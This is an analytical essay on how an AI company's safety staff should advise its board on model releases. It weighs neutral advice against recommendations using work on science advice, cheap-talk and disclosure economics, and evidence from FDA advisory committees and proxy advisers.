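Defenders of neutral advice usually have governments in mind. Betz argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals. Roussos describes a similar argument that officials should act on the values of the people they represent. Voters didn't choose the scientists, whose values are unlikely to be representative.

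A company's board doesn't have this kind of mandate. Shareholders usually elect the directors. A minister who accepts a 4% risk does so on behalf of people who can vote her government out, whereas a board that accepts the same risk imposes much of it on people who might be injured by the release and usually have no say. OpenAI's safety committee must decide by its mission to benefit humanity and not by profit, but the public didn't elect it. The law and the company's rules give a board the right to decide what the company does, but that doesn't mean the public has accepted the board's 6% limit.

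This doesn't mean that the staff's 3% should prevail. Nobody outside the company chose the staff either, and they may be unusually cautious. Roussos observes that people's attitudes to uncertainty, which reflect their values rather than their beliefs, may influence who volunteers to work on a danger. People who worry a lot about AI are presumably more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety. If the board lacks a mandate to expose the public to a risk, the natural remedy is for a body with a better mandate, such as a legislature or regulator, to set the limit. Until one does, the board has a stronger claim to decide than the staff, because it has a recognised right to do so. The premise about authority therefore still holds, but less strongly than it does for an elected government.

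### What do staff owe to people outside the company?

At the least, staff should tell the board who would bear the risk. It matters whether a serious incident would mainly hurt business customers who agreed to the terms or people who have never heard of the model. The 4% figure is the same either way, and a director who sees only that figure might assume the victims would be customers.

Staff can give this information and remain neutral. Liora Salter, whose study of regulatory science Roussos discusses, separates values from interests. Scientists can report what a chemical would do to factory workers, for example, without undermining their science or arguing for a particular rule. Safety staff can likewise write that most of the people harmed would be outsiders, and let the board decide how much that should matter.

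Roussos thinks advisers can also represent, imperfectly, people who are absent. In his example, a government protects a village by diverting floodwater onto farmland. If no farmer takes part in the discussion, a water specialist who knows the area can raise the loss of crops and livestock. He suggests that advisers could draw the values they bring in from a public consultation. Safety staff could do the same. If a survey showed that the public would accept only a 1% risk, the board should see that finding. But if staff simply assumed that the public shared their own limit of 3%, they would be presenting their values as the public's.

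### Are staff the board's instruments?

A board might accept all this and still think that employees should keep their moral views to themselves. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued against a similar view of civil servants, which he called the "ethic of neutrality", in *The Possibility of Administrative Ethics* (1985). On this view, officials should follow their organisation's principles rather than their own, and resign if they can't.

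Thompson objected that this underestimates how much discretion officials have. Safety staff use discretion whenever they turn three estimates into one, and no instruction from the board can remove it entirely. He also denied that taking a job means consenting to everything the organisation later asks. Many people can't easily afford to resign, and if the most scrupulous leave, people with fewer scruples take their posts. Officials also have options besides obeying and resigning, such as protesting inside the organisation while continuing to work.

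A recommendation against release must be one of the mildest forms of protest, because staff address it to the people entitled to decide, who remain free to reject it. A rule that staff may report only facts would be stricter than even the ethic of neutrality that Thompson attacks. Under that ethic, as he describes it, officials may argue with their superiors until a decision is final, and only then are they expected to comply.

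Defenders of neutral advice can answer that Thompson has shown only that staff remain responsible for their conduct, and that a responsible person can still keep her preferences out of her work, as a good interpreter does. This is fair, so Thompson's argument doesn't oblige staff to recommend anything. But an interpreter keeps quiet because it serves the people who rely on her. A duty for staff to stay neutral would need a similar justification, and being employees doesn't provide one. If a staff member expected a release to kill thousands of people and hadn't advised the board against it, "I was asked only for the facts" would be a weak excuse.

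### Is listing the options neutral?

Roger Pielke Jr.'s distinction between the issue advocate and the honest broker belongs to a set of four roles, which he set out in *The Honest Broker* (2007). The other two are less involved in the decision. In his restaurant example, the "pure scientist" offers research on nutrition, and the "science arbiter" answers factual questions such as where to find the nearest vegan restaurant. Safety staff could take any of the four roles:

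| Role | What safety staff would do |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publish research on how models fail, and leave the board to find it |
| Science arbiter | Answer "Is the risk below 6%?" when the board asks |
| Issue advocate | Argue for holding the model |
| Honest broker | Set out full release, limited release and a delay, with the consequences of each |

Pielke sees a use for all four roles. As Roussos summarizes him, the pure scientist and the arbiter suit decisions where people agree on values and uncertainty is low. When values are in dispute and uncertainty is high, advisers need to be brokers or advocates, and Pielke objects to advocacy only when experts hide it. A release that staff would refuse and the board would allow, based on an estimate between 2% and 7%, is clearly the second kind of decision. Pielke's scheme therefore gives little support to a "facts only" rule in the cases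 where staff and directors are most likely to disagree.

A company can use more than one advisory role for the same release. *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025), from Pielke's newsletter The Honest Broker, classes formal scientific assessments as arbitration because they record what experts think they know and where they disagree. A report on a model's test results could do the same job, and a separate paper could then set out the options.

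The options paper is harder to keep neutral. An honest broker is supposed to widen the board's choice, but nobody can list everything a company might do, and Roussos concludes that true neutrality is practically impossible here. His example is the British government's scientific advisory group on Covid-19. In February 2020 the group discussed restrictions on travel and movement, called them "draconian", and set them aside. The government imposed a lockdown the following month. Roussos suspects that the measures seemed unworkable to the members because they found them unacceptable, and that they weren't consciously making a moral judgement. That is his reading of the minutes, and the group also had a practical worry that the public wouldn't comply. But the members' medical expertise didn't qualify them to judge what a democracy should tolerate, and it may not have helped them much in predicting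 compliance either.

Safety staff could make this mistake in the company's favor. After a year of work and heavy spending on a model, abandoning it may seem so unrealistic that nobody thinks to list it as an option. Staff can disclose to the board only the omissions they know about, so someone else has to check the list, preferably someone who hasn't worked on the model.

Pielke's answer is to include options that look extreme. In *The IPCC Wants to be an Honest Broker* (2009), he welcomed a proposal from an IPCC planning meeting to explore scenarios such as an extreme expansion of nuclear or renewable energy, and to leave agreement on policy to policymakers. Staff following this advice would list both "release with no restrictions" and "never release", even if nobody in the company wanted either. Their list would still reflect their judgement, but they would find it harder to present a narrow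 set of options as the only ones.

A conditional recommendation, in which the board sets the goal and staff choose only the means, can still involve value judgments. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) reject this division of labor in environmental policy, arguing that experts can't give value-neutral recommendations even about means. Suppose the board asks staff to reduce the risk from 4% to 2%. Restricting the model to vetted customers or having people read more of the customers' conversations would each meet the target, but the first reduces access and the second reduces privacy. Staff who recommend one option have made that trade-off for the board, so they should at least mention the other.

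### Does a recommendation take the decision away?

Even if all three premises were true, it wouldn't follow that staff should leave out what they would do. A board that hears "we would hold the model" still has the same right to release it. The board's authority justifies a rule against recommendations only if recommendations weaken that authority in practice, perhaps because directors stop thinking for themselves. A defender of neutrality could also argue that advisers lose credibility when they take sides. Both claims are about how people behave, so they need behavioral evidence.

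The board's authority does support a right to usable findings. A director should be able to cross out the recommendation and still have what she needs to decide. This rules out a memo that says only "we recommend holding," but allows one that gives the three estimates, describes who would be hurt, lists the options, and ends, "We would hold, because we would not accept more than 3%."

A defender of neutrality could object that once a director has read a recommendation, she can't help knowing what the staff want, and may find it awkward to vote against them. That is a good reason to let the board choose whether to receive one. If it would rather form its own view first, it can ask for a memo without a recommendation, and staff should normally agree. It can also waive that right by asking staff what they would do, in which case they should answer.

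The exception is a release that staff believe would do catastrophic harm to people outside the company. The directors' preference for a certain kind of memo matters much less than the lives of people who have no vote on the release. Staff should then tell the board that they would stop the release, even if the board has not asked.

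## What does a board learn from a recommendation when staff are more cautious than it is?

If staff recommend holding and say nothing more, the board can infer only that the risk is above the staff's limit. Even so, the board usually does well to follow staff who are a little more cautious than it is. If they are much more cautious, it does better to ignore them, but then it also ignores their warnings when the danger is real. Economists have explained why, using models in which both sides reason perfectly and know each other's aims. No real board meets those conditions, but the models show what a director should want to know about the staff.

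### The 4% case as a model

Suppose the staff measure the risk exactly and nobody else can see it. Before hearing from them, the board thinks the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The board's limit is 6%, meaning it would hold a release with a higher risk, and it knows the staff's limit. The value of a release falls linearly as the risk rises, so the board only has to compare the average risk, given what it has heard, with 6%. Without advice, the average is 5%, so the board would release.

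Staff with a 3% limit recommend holding whenever the risk is above 3%. The board infers from "hold" that the risk is between 3% and 10%, which averages 6.5%. It can't tell a 4% case from a 9% case, and the average is over its limit, so it holds. If the true figure is 4%, the board has held back a model that it would have released had it known the figure.

If the staff's limit is 1%, a "hold" recommendation means the risk is between 1% and 10%. The average of that range is 5.5%, which is below the board's limit of 6%, so the board releases. It also releases when staff recommend release, so it releases every time, even when the risk is 9% and both sides would want to hold if they knew the figure. The board's response to "hold" changes at a staff limit of 2%, because the average of 2% and 10% is 6%.

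If the board could trust a report of the risk figure, it would release below 6% and hold above it, however cautious the staff were. We can compare outcomes by scoring a release as the board's 6% limit minus the risk, in percentage points, and a hold as zero. A release at 4% risk scores 2, and one at 9% scores −3.

| What the board receives | When it releases | How often it goes against its own limit | Average score |
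|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Always | 40% of cases (risk above 6%) | 1.00 |
| Recommendation, staff limit 1% | Always | 40% of cases (risk above 6%) | 1.00 |
| Recommendation, staff limit 3% | Risk below 3% | 30% of cases (risk from 3% to 6%) | 1.35 |
| A figure it can trust | Risk below 6% | Never | 1.80 |

So a bare recommendation from the 3% staff is worth something to the board, but less than half of what the figure would add.

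Whether staff do better by giving the figure depends on their limit. Staff with a 3% limit get their way more often if they leave it out, because the board then also holds between 3% and 6%. Staff with a 1% limit do much better by giving the figure, since the board will then at least hold above 6%. In this model, the most cautious staff have the most to gain from neutral advice.

The 1% staff could also regain some influence by promising to recommend holding only above 3%. But at 2% they would be tempted to write "hold" anyway, and a board that expected this would go back to ignoring them. They would need to agree the rule in advance and let someone check that they followed it.

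### Why can't staff just report the number?

Staff can report a figure, but the board may have no reason to believe it. Suppose staff want a hold above 3%, but they know the board holds only above 6%. They measure 4%, which the board can't check, and write "7%" to get the hold. They would write the same if they had measured 3.5% or 9%. A board that understands this will read "7%" as "somewhere above 3%", so it learns no more than it would from a recommendation to hold.

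Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the general problem of an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

The result is easiest to see in a decision with many possible answers, such as how strict a model's safeguards should be. In this example, risk and strictness are both rated from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest rating and not a probability, and every level of risk is equally likely. The board wants strictness to equal the risk, while the staff always want 0.05 more. If the board believed every number, staff who found a risk of 0.40 would report 0.45. The board would learn to subtract 0.05, the staff would respond by adding 0.10, and soon the board could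 no longer infer the risk from an exact number.

The board can still believe staff who report risk in broad categories. To exaggerate, staff would have to move up a whole category, which might lead the board to set much stricter safeguards than even staff want. With a gap of 0.05 between the strictness staff prefer and the strictness the board prefers, the board can believe at most three messages: "low" for risks up to about 0.13, "medium" up to about 0.47, and "high" above that. It responds to each with the middle of the range, setting strictness at about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

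When a risk is exactly at the upper cut-off of 0.47, the staff would like strictness of 0.52. Reporting "medium" would get them 0.30 and reporting "high" would get them 0.73. Both are about 0.22 away from what they want, so they have no preference between them. They prefer "medium" if the risk is slightly lower and "high" if it is slightly higher, so using the categories honestly also suits them best.

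The formula follows from making the staff indifferent at every cut-off. If the gap is b, each category must be 4b wider than the one below it, which here gives widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. N categories fit on the scale only if

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1.

When the gap b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three categories and 1.2 with four, so the recommendation can have at most three categories. When the gap is 0.25 or more, even two categories are too many, and the board learns nothing from the recommendation.

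The categories get wider towards the top because the staff are tempted to exaggerate the risk. A director should therefore learn quite a lot when cautious staff say "low", but less when they say "high", which covers more than half the scale. More expertise wouldn't help, since these staff already know the risk exactly. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory of how leaders get advice from experts, also describes a tension between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect.

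People seem to be somewhat more honest than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as predicted, but their messages were consistently more informative than the theory allows. The subjects weren't safety staff, so the experiments can't show how much extra honesty a board should count on.

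Even staff who are too cautious to be believed about a single release may be useful in comparing several. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) point out that the incentive to exaggerate limits communication when it concerns a single dimension. If a board has money to strengthen the safeguards on only one of three models, staff who want to strengthen all three equally have no obvious reason to lie about which is the most dangerous.

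### When would the board do better to let staff decide?

In the safeguards example, the board does better by letting staff choose how strict to be than by listening to them and deciding for itself. If staff report honestly in three categories, the board's choice has an average squared error of about 0.016, measured from the strictness it would have chosen if it had known the risk. If staff choose, they are always 0.05 too strict, for a squared error of 0.0025, about a sixth as large. With these assumptions, letting staff decide stays better until the gap between their preferred strictness and the board's reaches about 0.29, which is beyond the point where the board can no longer learn anything from what staff say.

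*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal, here the board, prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The release model fits this result. A board that always follows its 3% staff has in effect delegated the decision to them, and it gains by doing so. If it delegated to the 1% staff, its average score would be 0.55, worse than the 1.00 it gets with no advice.

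Dessein finds that a principal who delegates a decision is typically worse off keeping a veto, unless the conflict between the two sides is extreme. A board that keeps a veto in case staff go too far may therefore do worse, plausibly because staff who expect to be overruled will start tailoring their proposals again. Dessein also finds that the principal should sometimes delegate to an intermediary, which for a release might mean an executive whose limit lies between the staff's and the board's.

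The board could also hand over only part of its control. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, shows that this can improve communication when two activities are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. A board might keep the release decision and let staff control monitoring of the released model. These activities are complementary because good monitoring makes a wide release more attractive. When two activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

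This analysis counts only the board's own losses. It doesn't address whether the board is allowed to delegate the decision, and it leaves out people outside the company, who might be better off with the staff's limit than with the board's.

### How can staff without the right to decide end up deciding?

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". A principal can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she will approve it if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because her own choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

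In their model, the principal learns the facts for herself with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. The subordinate in effect decides whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If a board has a 20% chance of working out the risk for itself and its staff have a 90% chance, the staff in effect make 72% of the decisions, even though the board formally makes all of them.

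A subordinate's real authority grows when the principal is overloaded or short of time. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who wait for the documents before getting involved and usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A board that gets its safety memo the night before a launch is in much the same position, even if its charter gives it the final decision.

But the subordinate in the model is whoever brings the proposal, and at an AI company that may be the product team. A busy board could then be approving releases it hasn't examined, while its safety staff have no real authority. Directors who worry about deferring too much to cautious staff should also ask whose proposals they approve without review.

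One remedy is for the board to investigate more, but subordinates put less effort into finding things out when they expect to be overruled. They may also withhold information that would help the principal investigate. In the model, they do this when the two sides' aims are far apart, but may willingly help when their aims are close. The 3% staff have a similar reason to leave out their figure, since the board would use a figure of 4% to overrule them.

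### What does a board learn when staff go neutral?

Suppose the 3% staff recommend release when they put the risk below 3%, and otherwise send a neutral memo without a figure. A board that knows this habit will infer from a neutral memo that the risk is between 3% and 10%. The average is again 6.5%, so the board holds, just as if the staff had written "hold". A board that doesn't know the habit may infer nothing about the risk from the memo, assume the average of 5%, and release. Staff can avoid this misunderstanding by choosing the form of their advice before they see the results and using it every time.

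The underlying argument, which economists call unraveling, goes back to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom imagined a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman hides is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

At an AI company, the product team might be in the salesman's position. Suppose it wants as wide a release as possible, and the board narrows the release as its estimate of the risk rises. The team has a test figure that the board can verify, where higher means riskier, and such figures are spread evenly from 0% to 10%. If every team hid its figure, the board would assume the average, 5%, so teams with figures below 5% would gain by showing them. The figures still hidden would then average 7.5%, so teams below 7.5% would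 show theirs too. This continues until the board treats a missing figure as 10%.

When safety staff are more cautious than the board, they gain by showing high figures, so a missing figure should make the board suspect a low risk rather than a high one. The board ignores a "hold" without a figure from the 1% staff, so if they found a risk of 9% and could prove it, they would include the figure. If they don't include one, the board can reasonably suspect that the risk is below 6%. It can get the same result from the 3% staff by announcing that it won't hold a model without a figure. They will then prove every risk above 6%, and the board will reach the top score of 1.80.

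That rule would be dangerous in practice. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect concealment, but a board often can't tell whether staff are hiding a figure or never had one. Staff facing a new kind of threat may be unable to produce one. If the board treated a missing figure as a low one, it would release the models its staff understood least. It should at least let staff explain why they have no figure.

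Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A director with time for only three of twenty test results can reason similarly. If cautious staff chose the three, the other seventeen are probably no more alarming than the mildest of them. If the product team chose them, she should assume that the others are at least as bad as the worst of the three.

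### Why would staff shade their advice towards what the board expects?

So far we have assumed that staff care only about the decision. They also care about their careers and about whether the board will listen to them next time, and both concerns can lead them to understate a risk.

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) is about managers who can't observe how hard a subordinate has worked on a question, so they judge his report partly by whether it matches their own impression. A subordinate who can guess that impression will move his report towards it. Suppose a chief executive thinks the risk is about 2%, and staff who have measured 6% report 4% to avoid looking incompetent. The chief executive will think that independent work has roughly confirmed his guess, although staff adjusted their figure to be closer to it. The company could stop rewarding agreement, but in Prendergast's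 model this also weakens the incentive to work hard.

Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that advisers may shade their advice even if they want exactly what the decision-maker wants. Suppose the board thinks its safety team is equally likely to be sensible, meaning it shares the board's 6% limit, or alarmist, meaning it always recommends holding. A sensible team giving honest advice would recommend holding in 40% of cases. After one "hold", the board's confidence that the team is sensible should fall from 50% to about 29%. After one "release", it should rise to 100%, since an alarmist team never recommends release.

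A sensible team that finds a 7% risk in a minor release might therefore recommend release, so that the board will believe the team's warning about a more dangerous model next year. In Morris's model, if the adviser cares enough about the future, today's advice conveys no information. Staying neutral lets staff avoid both the false "release" and the damaging "hold", but only until the board notices when they do it. The board will then treat neutrality as a "hold" and trust them less for that too.

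### Where does a real company differ from these models?

The biggest difference from Crawford and Sobel's model is that staff and directors usually deal with each other more than once. An adviser who exaggerates may get caught, and *The Economics of Advice* (2011) notes that good advice brings repeat business and favorable publicity, which can offset an adviser's bias. These incentives are weak for rare disasters. At a true risk of 4%, 24 out of 25 releases go a year without a serious incident, so a year without one hardly shows whether staff who wrote 4% were right or should have written 1%. Repeated contact also makes advisers worry about their reputation, as Morris describes, so it doesn't clearly make advice more honest.

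The models also make extreme assumptions about evidence. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, Grossman and Milgrom assume that people can withhold information but can't lie, whereas Crawford and Sobel let the sender lie freely. A safety memo falls somewhere between. A qualified person can check test logs and records of attempts to break the safeguards, but can't check in the same way the judgement that turns conflicting results into "4%". A board can check more of the memo if it asks for the underlying results and has someone who understands them read them. The more it can check, the less it matters that its staff are more cautious than it is.

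Real staff also choose what to investigate. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender decides which information to gather, and gathering it takes effort. In this version, the sender reports everything she learns, because she has no reason to spend effort on results she would rather not report. The board might get a candid memo about a badly chosen set of tests, so it should ask what the staff decided not to test and why.

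Finally, the models fix both limits in advance and assume that the board knows the staff's limit, but most boards would have to ask. Directors may also react differently to the same advice. For example, if the staff with a 3% limit recommend "hold", a director with a limit of 6% would hold and one with a limit of 7% would release. Staff can also change a director's limit by explaining how bad an incident would be. None of these models includes that effect, because their advisers can convey only how large the risk is.

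## How far do decision-makers follow recommendations?

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decisions match its outside advisers' recommendations roughly 80% to 90% of the time. This doesn't show how much influence the advisers have, because the FDA would often have reached the same decision from the trial results alone. Few studies can show what decision-makers would have done without a recommendation, which we need to know to measure how far they follow one.

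### How often does the FDA follow its advisory committees?

Before deciding on a drug or medical device, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public. Most meetings end in a vote on a question such as whether the agency should approve the product. The vote is a recommendation that the FDA doesn't have to follow.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation in 22% of them. In those cases, the agency was stricter than its committee 62 times and more lenient 21 times (Brennan, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 2019).

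This makes the FDA look much more cautious than its advisers, but it had more chances to be stricter because the committees had recommended in favor far more often than against. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA was stricter after 23% of favorable recommendations and more lenient after 19% of unfavorable ones. At those rates, it was almost as likely to depart from an unfavorable recommendation as from a favorable one.

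For safety staff, the most relevant of these meetings are the 27 about safety action, such as a new warning or a withdrawal, on products already on the market. The FDA went against the committee in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had not taken the recommended action within a year. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is a recommendation to restrict or withdraw a model that customers are already using.

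Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and tracked the FDA's actions for longer. By November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could assess, or 88%. For safety actions, 23 of 26 matched. The two studies cover different products and years, but the longer follow-up probably explains part of the difference, since an agency that hasn't added a warning after one year may still add it after three.

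For new drugs, the length of the wait changes the picture in a different way:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within one year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had followed positive and negative votes about equally often. By November 2022, it had approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. Half of these approvals came more than 700 days after the vote, compared with a median of 74 days after a positive vote. New evidence may have emerged in that time, so many of the late approvals may not have overruled the committee's judgement of the original evidence. The FDA asked committees to vote again on only six of the drugs they had voted against. They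 voted in favor of all six, and the FDA approved them.

A recommendation to hold back a model can go out of date. If the company improves the safeguards and releases the model eight months later, the board hasn't necessarily rejected its staff's advice, but it won't know whether they still object unless it asks them again.

### Why isn't agreement the same as deference?

At the one-year mark, votes and actions on new drugs matched in 86% of cases. Chance alone would produce much of that. Committees voted for 69% of the drugs and the FDA approved 63%, so two bodies deciding at random at those rates would still have matched about 55% of the time:

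0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.37 ≈ 0.55

The other 31 percentage points could come from the committees' influence or from two sets of experts reading the same trials. Daval and colleagues offer several explanations for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may convince the agency, or they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway. The FDA may also organize a committee in a way that favors the decision it wants.

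How often a board agrees with its staff's recommendations doesn't show how much they influence its decisions. Suppose a board agrees with the staff on 86 of 100 releases. The recommendations have made little difference if the board would have agreed on 80 after reading only the test results, but a lot if it would have agreed on only 55.

Even when a recommendation changes a director's mind, the director may not be deferring to staff, because the staff's reasons may have been convincing. A study of deference therefore has to distinguish influence from prior agreement, and deference from persuasion. Comparing votes with decisions can't make either distinction.

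Disagreement is also hard to interpret. In 2019 a committee voted 8–5 to delay approval of Xpovio, a cancer drug, until results from a larger trial were available. The FDA approved it anyway, but the agency had also seen confidential early data from that trial. It may have given the vote a lot of weight but given the new data more.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a divided committee. This could be a sign of deference, because a split panel has less authority than a unanimous one. But when the evidence divides a committee, the agency is also likely to disagree with the committee's conclusion, even if it ignores the vote.

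### What happened with aducanumab?

The FDA's best-known disagreement with a committee was over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. One of the drug's two large trials appeared to succeed and the other failed. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

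The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. The drug reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The committee hadn't voted on that argument, so the agency could say it had answered a different question. Three committee members still resigned over the decision.

The decision was shocking partly because it was so unusual. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* describes a study by the consultancy 3D Communications that found only six approvals after negative votes between 2017 and 2022. Daval and colleagues think the episode showed how an agency's reputation can suffer when it overrules advisers without adequate justification. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, was among the three who resigned, but their counts come from public records.

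Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024, saying its reasons had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, had restricted coverage, and sales were small, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the committee was right. After approval, though, doctors and insurers still had to decide whether to prescribe or cover the drug. They knew about the committee's objections and could weigh them, whereas a safety team's recommendation to a company board is normally confidential.

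### What has the FDA done about committee votes since?

The FDA first debated how much its advisory committees ("adcomms") should vote. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Califf Says Adcomm Votes Not Vanishing Completely* reports that Robert Califf, the agency's commissioner until January 2025, held controversial views on voting but told senators that no one was advocating an end to it. In Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform*, Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, described voting as largely a way to find out what members think. If so, a discussion without a vote may sometimes serve the same purpose.

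In 2025, the FDA's new leaders turned away from advisory committees. George Tidmarsh, then the agency's head of drug evaluation, said in September that he didn't think meetings on individual drugs were needed. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he preferred to have a committee study how best to evaluate a type of drug, such as which outcomes a trial should measure. The committee would then have advised the FDA on how to decide, instead of recommending a decision on each drug.

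The FDA went against three of its seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes is a very small sample. Even at the earlier rate, the agency would go against at least three out of seven about 9% of the time.

FDA advisory committees held their first meeting in nine months on 30 April 2026, and Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, decided to restore their routine use, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026). The committees still vote, and in September a panel recommended approving a blood test for many kinds of cancer, according to WVIA's *FDA advisory panel recommends a first* (2026).

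One of the 2026 cases is unusually informative because the FDA recorded what its reviewers wanted. The agency had twice rejected Replimune's melanoma drug. Before the committee met in July, reviewers called the trial data "not interpretable", according to BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*. The committee voted 10–3 in favor, and the FDA approved the drug a week later. BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* describes an internal memo showing that the review team had agreed to reject it a third time. A senior official overruled the team, and the committee's vote was a major factor in that decision.

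The vote probably changed the outcome, though no one can say that about most of the 262 matches Daval and colleagues counted. However, the memo is the agency's own justification, and the official might have approved the drug anyway. The memo also doesn't show whether the official deferred to the experts or found their reasoning convincing.

In the same month, a different committee voted in favor of letting certain pharmacies dispense two peptides, against the advice of the FDA's staff. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and people inject these two in the hope of better health. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) called the vote highly unusual. According to BioCentury, seven members of the panel had ties to peptide businesses, so the panel's independence from the staff is not good evidence of careful judgement.

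### How much do recommendations move shareholders?

Shareholder voting offers better evidence of influence. Most large investors own shares in too many companies to study every vote, so they pay firms called proxy advisers to research proposals and recommend how to vote. Proposals that the largest adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), opposes usually get less support, but investors may have disliked those proposals anyway.

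Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, tried to remove this overlap statistically. They studied uncontested director elections and adjusted for features of the companies and candidates that matter to investors. They estimated that an ISS recommendation shifted 6% to 10% of the votes, much less than popular accounts claimed. But if ISS and investors both noticed something that wasn't in the data, the estimate would still count some agreement as influence.

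Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, found a way around this using "say on pay" proposals, in which shareholders vote on executives' pay. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined pay more closely at companies whose shareholder returns were below their industry's median, and it was more likely to recommend voting against their proposals. Companies just below the median are almost the same as those just above it, so the recommendations could explain a sudden drop in shareholder support at the cut-off, while the small difference in returns could not.

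Suppose companies just below the cut-off are 20 percentage points more likely to get a negative recommendation than those just above it, and their average support is 5 points lower. If the recommendations caused the whole drop, each negative recommendation lowered support by 5 / 0.20 = 25 points. The 20 and the 5 are invented, but 25 points is the effect that Malenko and Shen found.

This design separates influence from prior agreement, though only for companies near the cut-off. It separates deference from persuasion less easily, because ISS sends its clients an analysis along with the recommendation, and looking more closely at a company's pay may give ISS better arguments. Some investors may have simply followed the "against" recommendation, while others read the analysis and agreed with it.

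### Why is Glass Lewis ending its standard recommendations?

Glass Lewis, the main rival of ISS, has decided to stop giving clients a single standard recommendation on each vote. Announcing the change in October 2025, Glass Lewis (2025) said that investors' priorities had diverged, particularly between Europe and the United States, and that AI had made customized advice practical. It also hoped to remove "the perception of influence". Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End to Benchmark Recommendations* (2025) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the change was indirectly a result of criticism from Republican politicians.

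Glass Lewis has postponed the change by eight months, to September 2027, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026). The existing standard guidelines will still apply to the main season of shareholder meetings in 2027. After that, clients will choose among four reports. One is more lenient toward companies with strong returns, one emphasizes core governance standards, and the other two give more weight to sustainability.

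Each report will still recommend how to vote, so Glass Lewis isn't becoming neutral. It is moving to something like a conditional recommendation, in which the client chooses the values and Glass Lewis works out the vote. ISS has gone further with one of its products, launching research services that leave out voting recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025).

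Meridian Compensation Partners expects Glass Lewis's four reports to have little effect on votes about pay and directors, because Glass Lewis's clients already use its research in a similar way. FTI Consulting put the share of clients relying on Glass Lewis's standard policy at 30%. But Meridian also predicts that index funds and public pension funds will mostly choose the report on core governance, which would give it substantial influence. Even with four recommendations to choose from, investors can still follow one without much thought.

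### How much weight do people give advice in experiments?

Laboratory experiments can measure something that the FDA and shareholder studies can't, namely what each person thought before hearing the advice. In a typical experiment, people estimate a number, see someone else's estimate, and then give a final answer. Researchers calculate how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

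If a director first puts the risk at 2%, hears "6%" from staff, and settles on 3.2%, she has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

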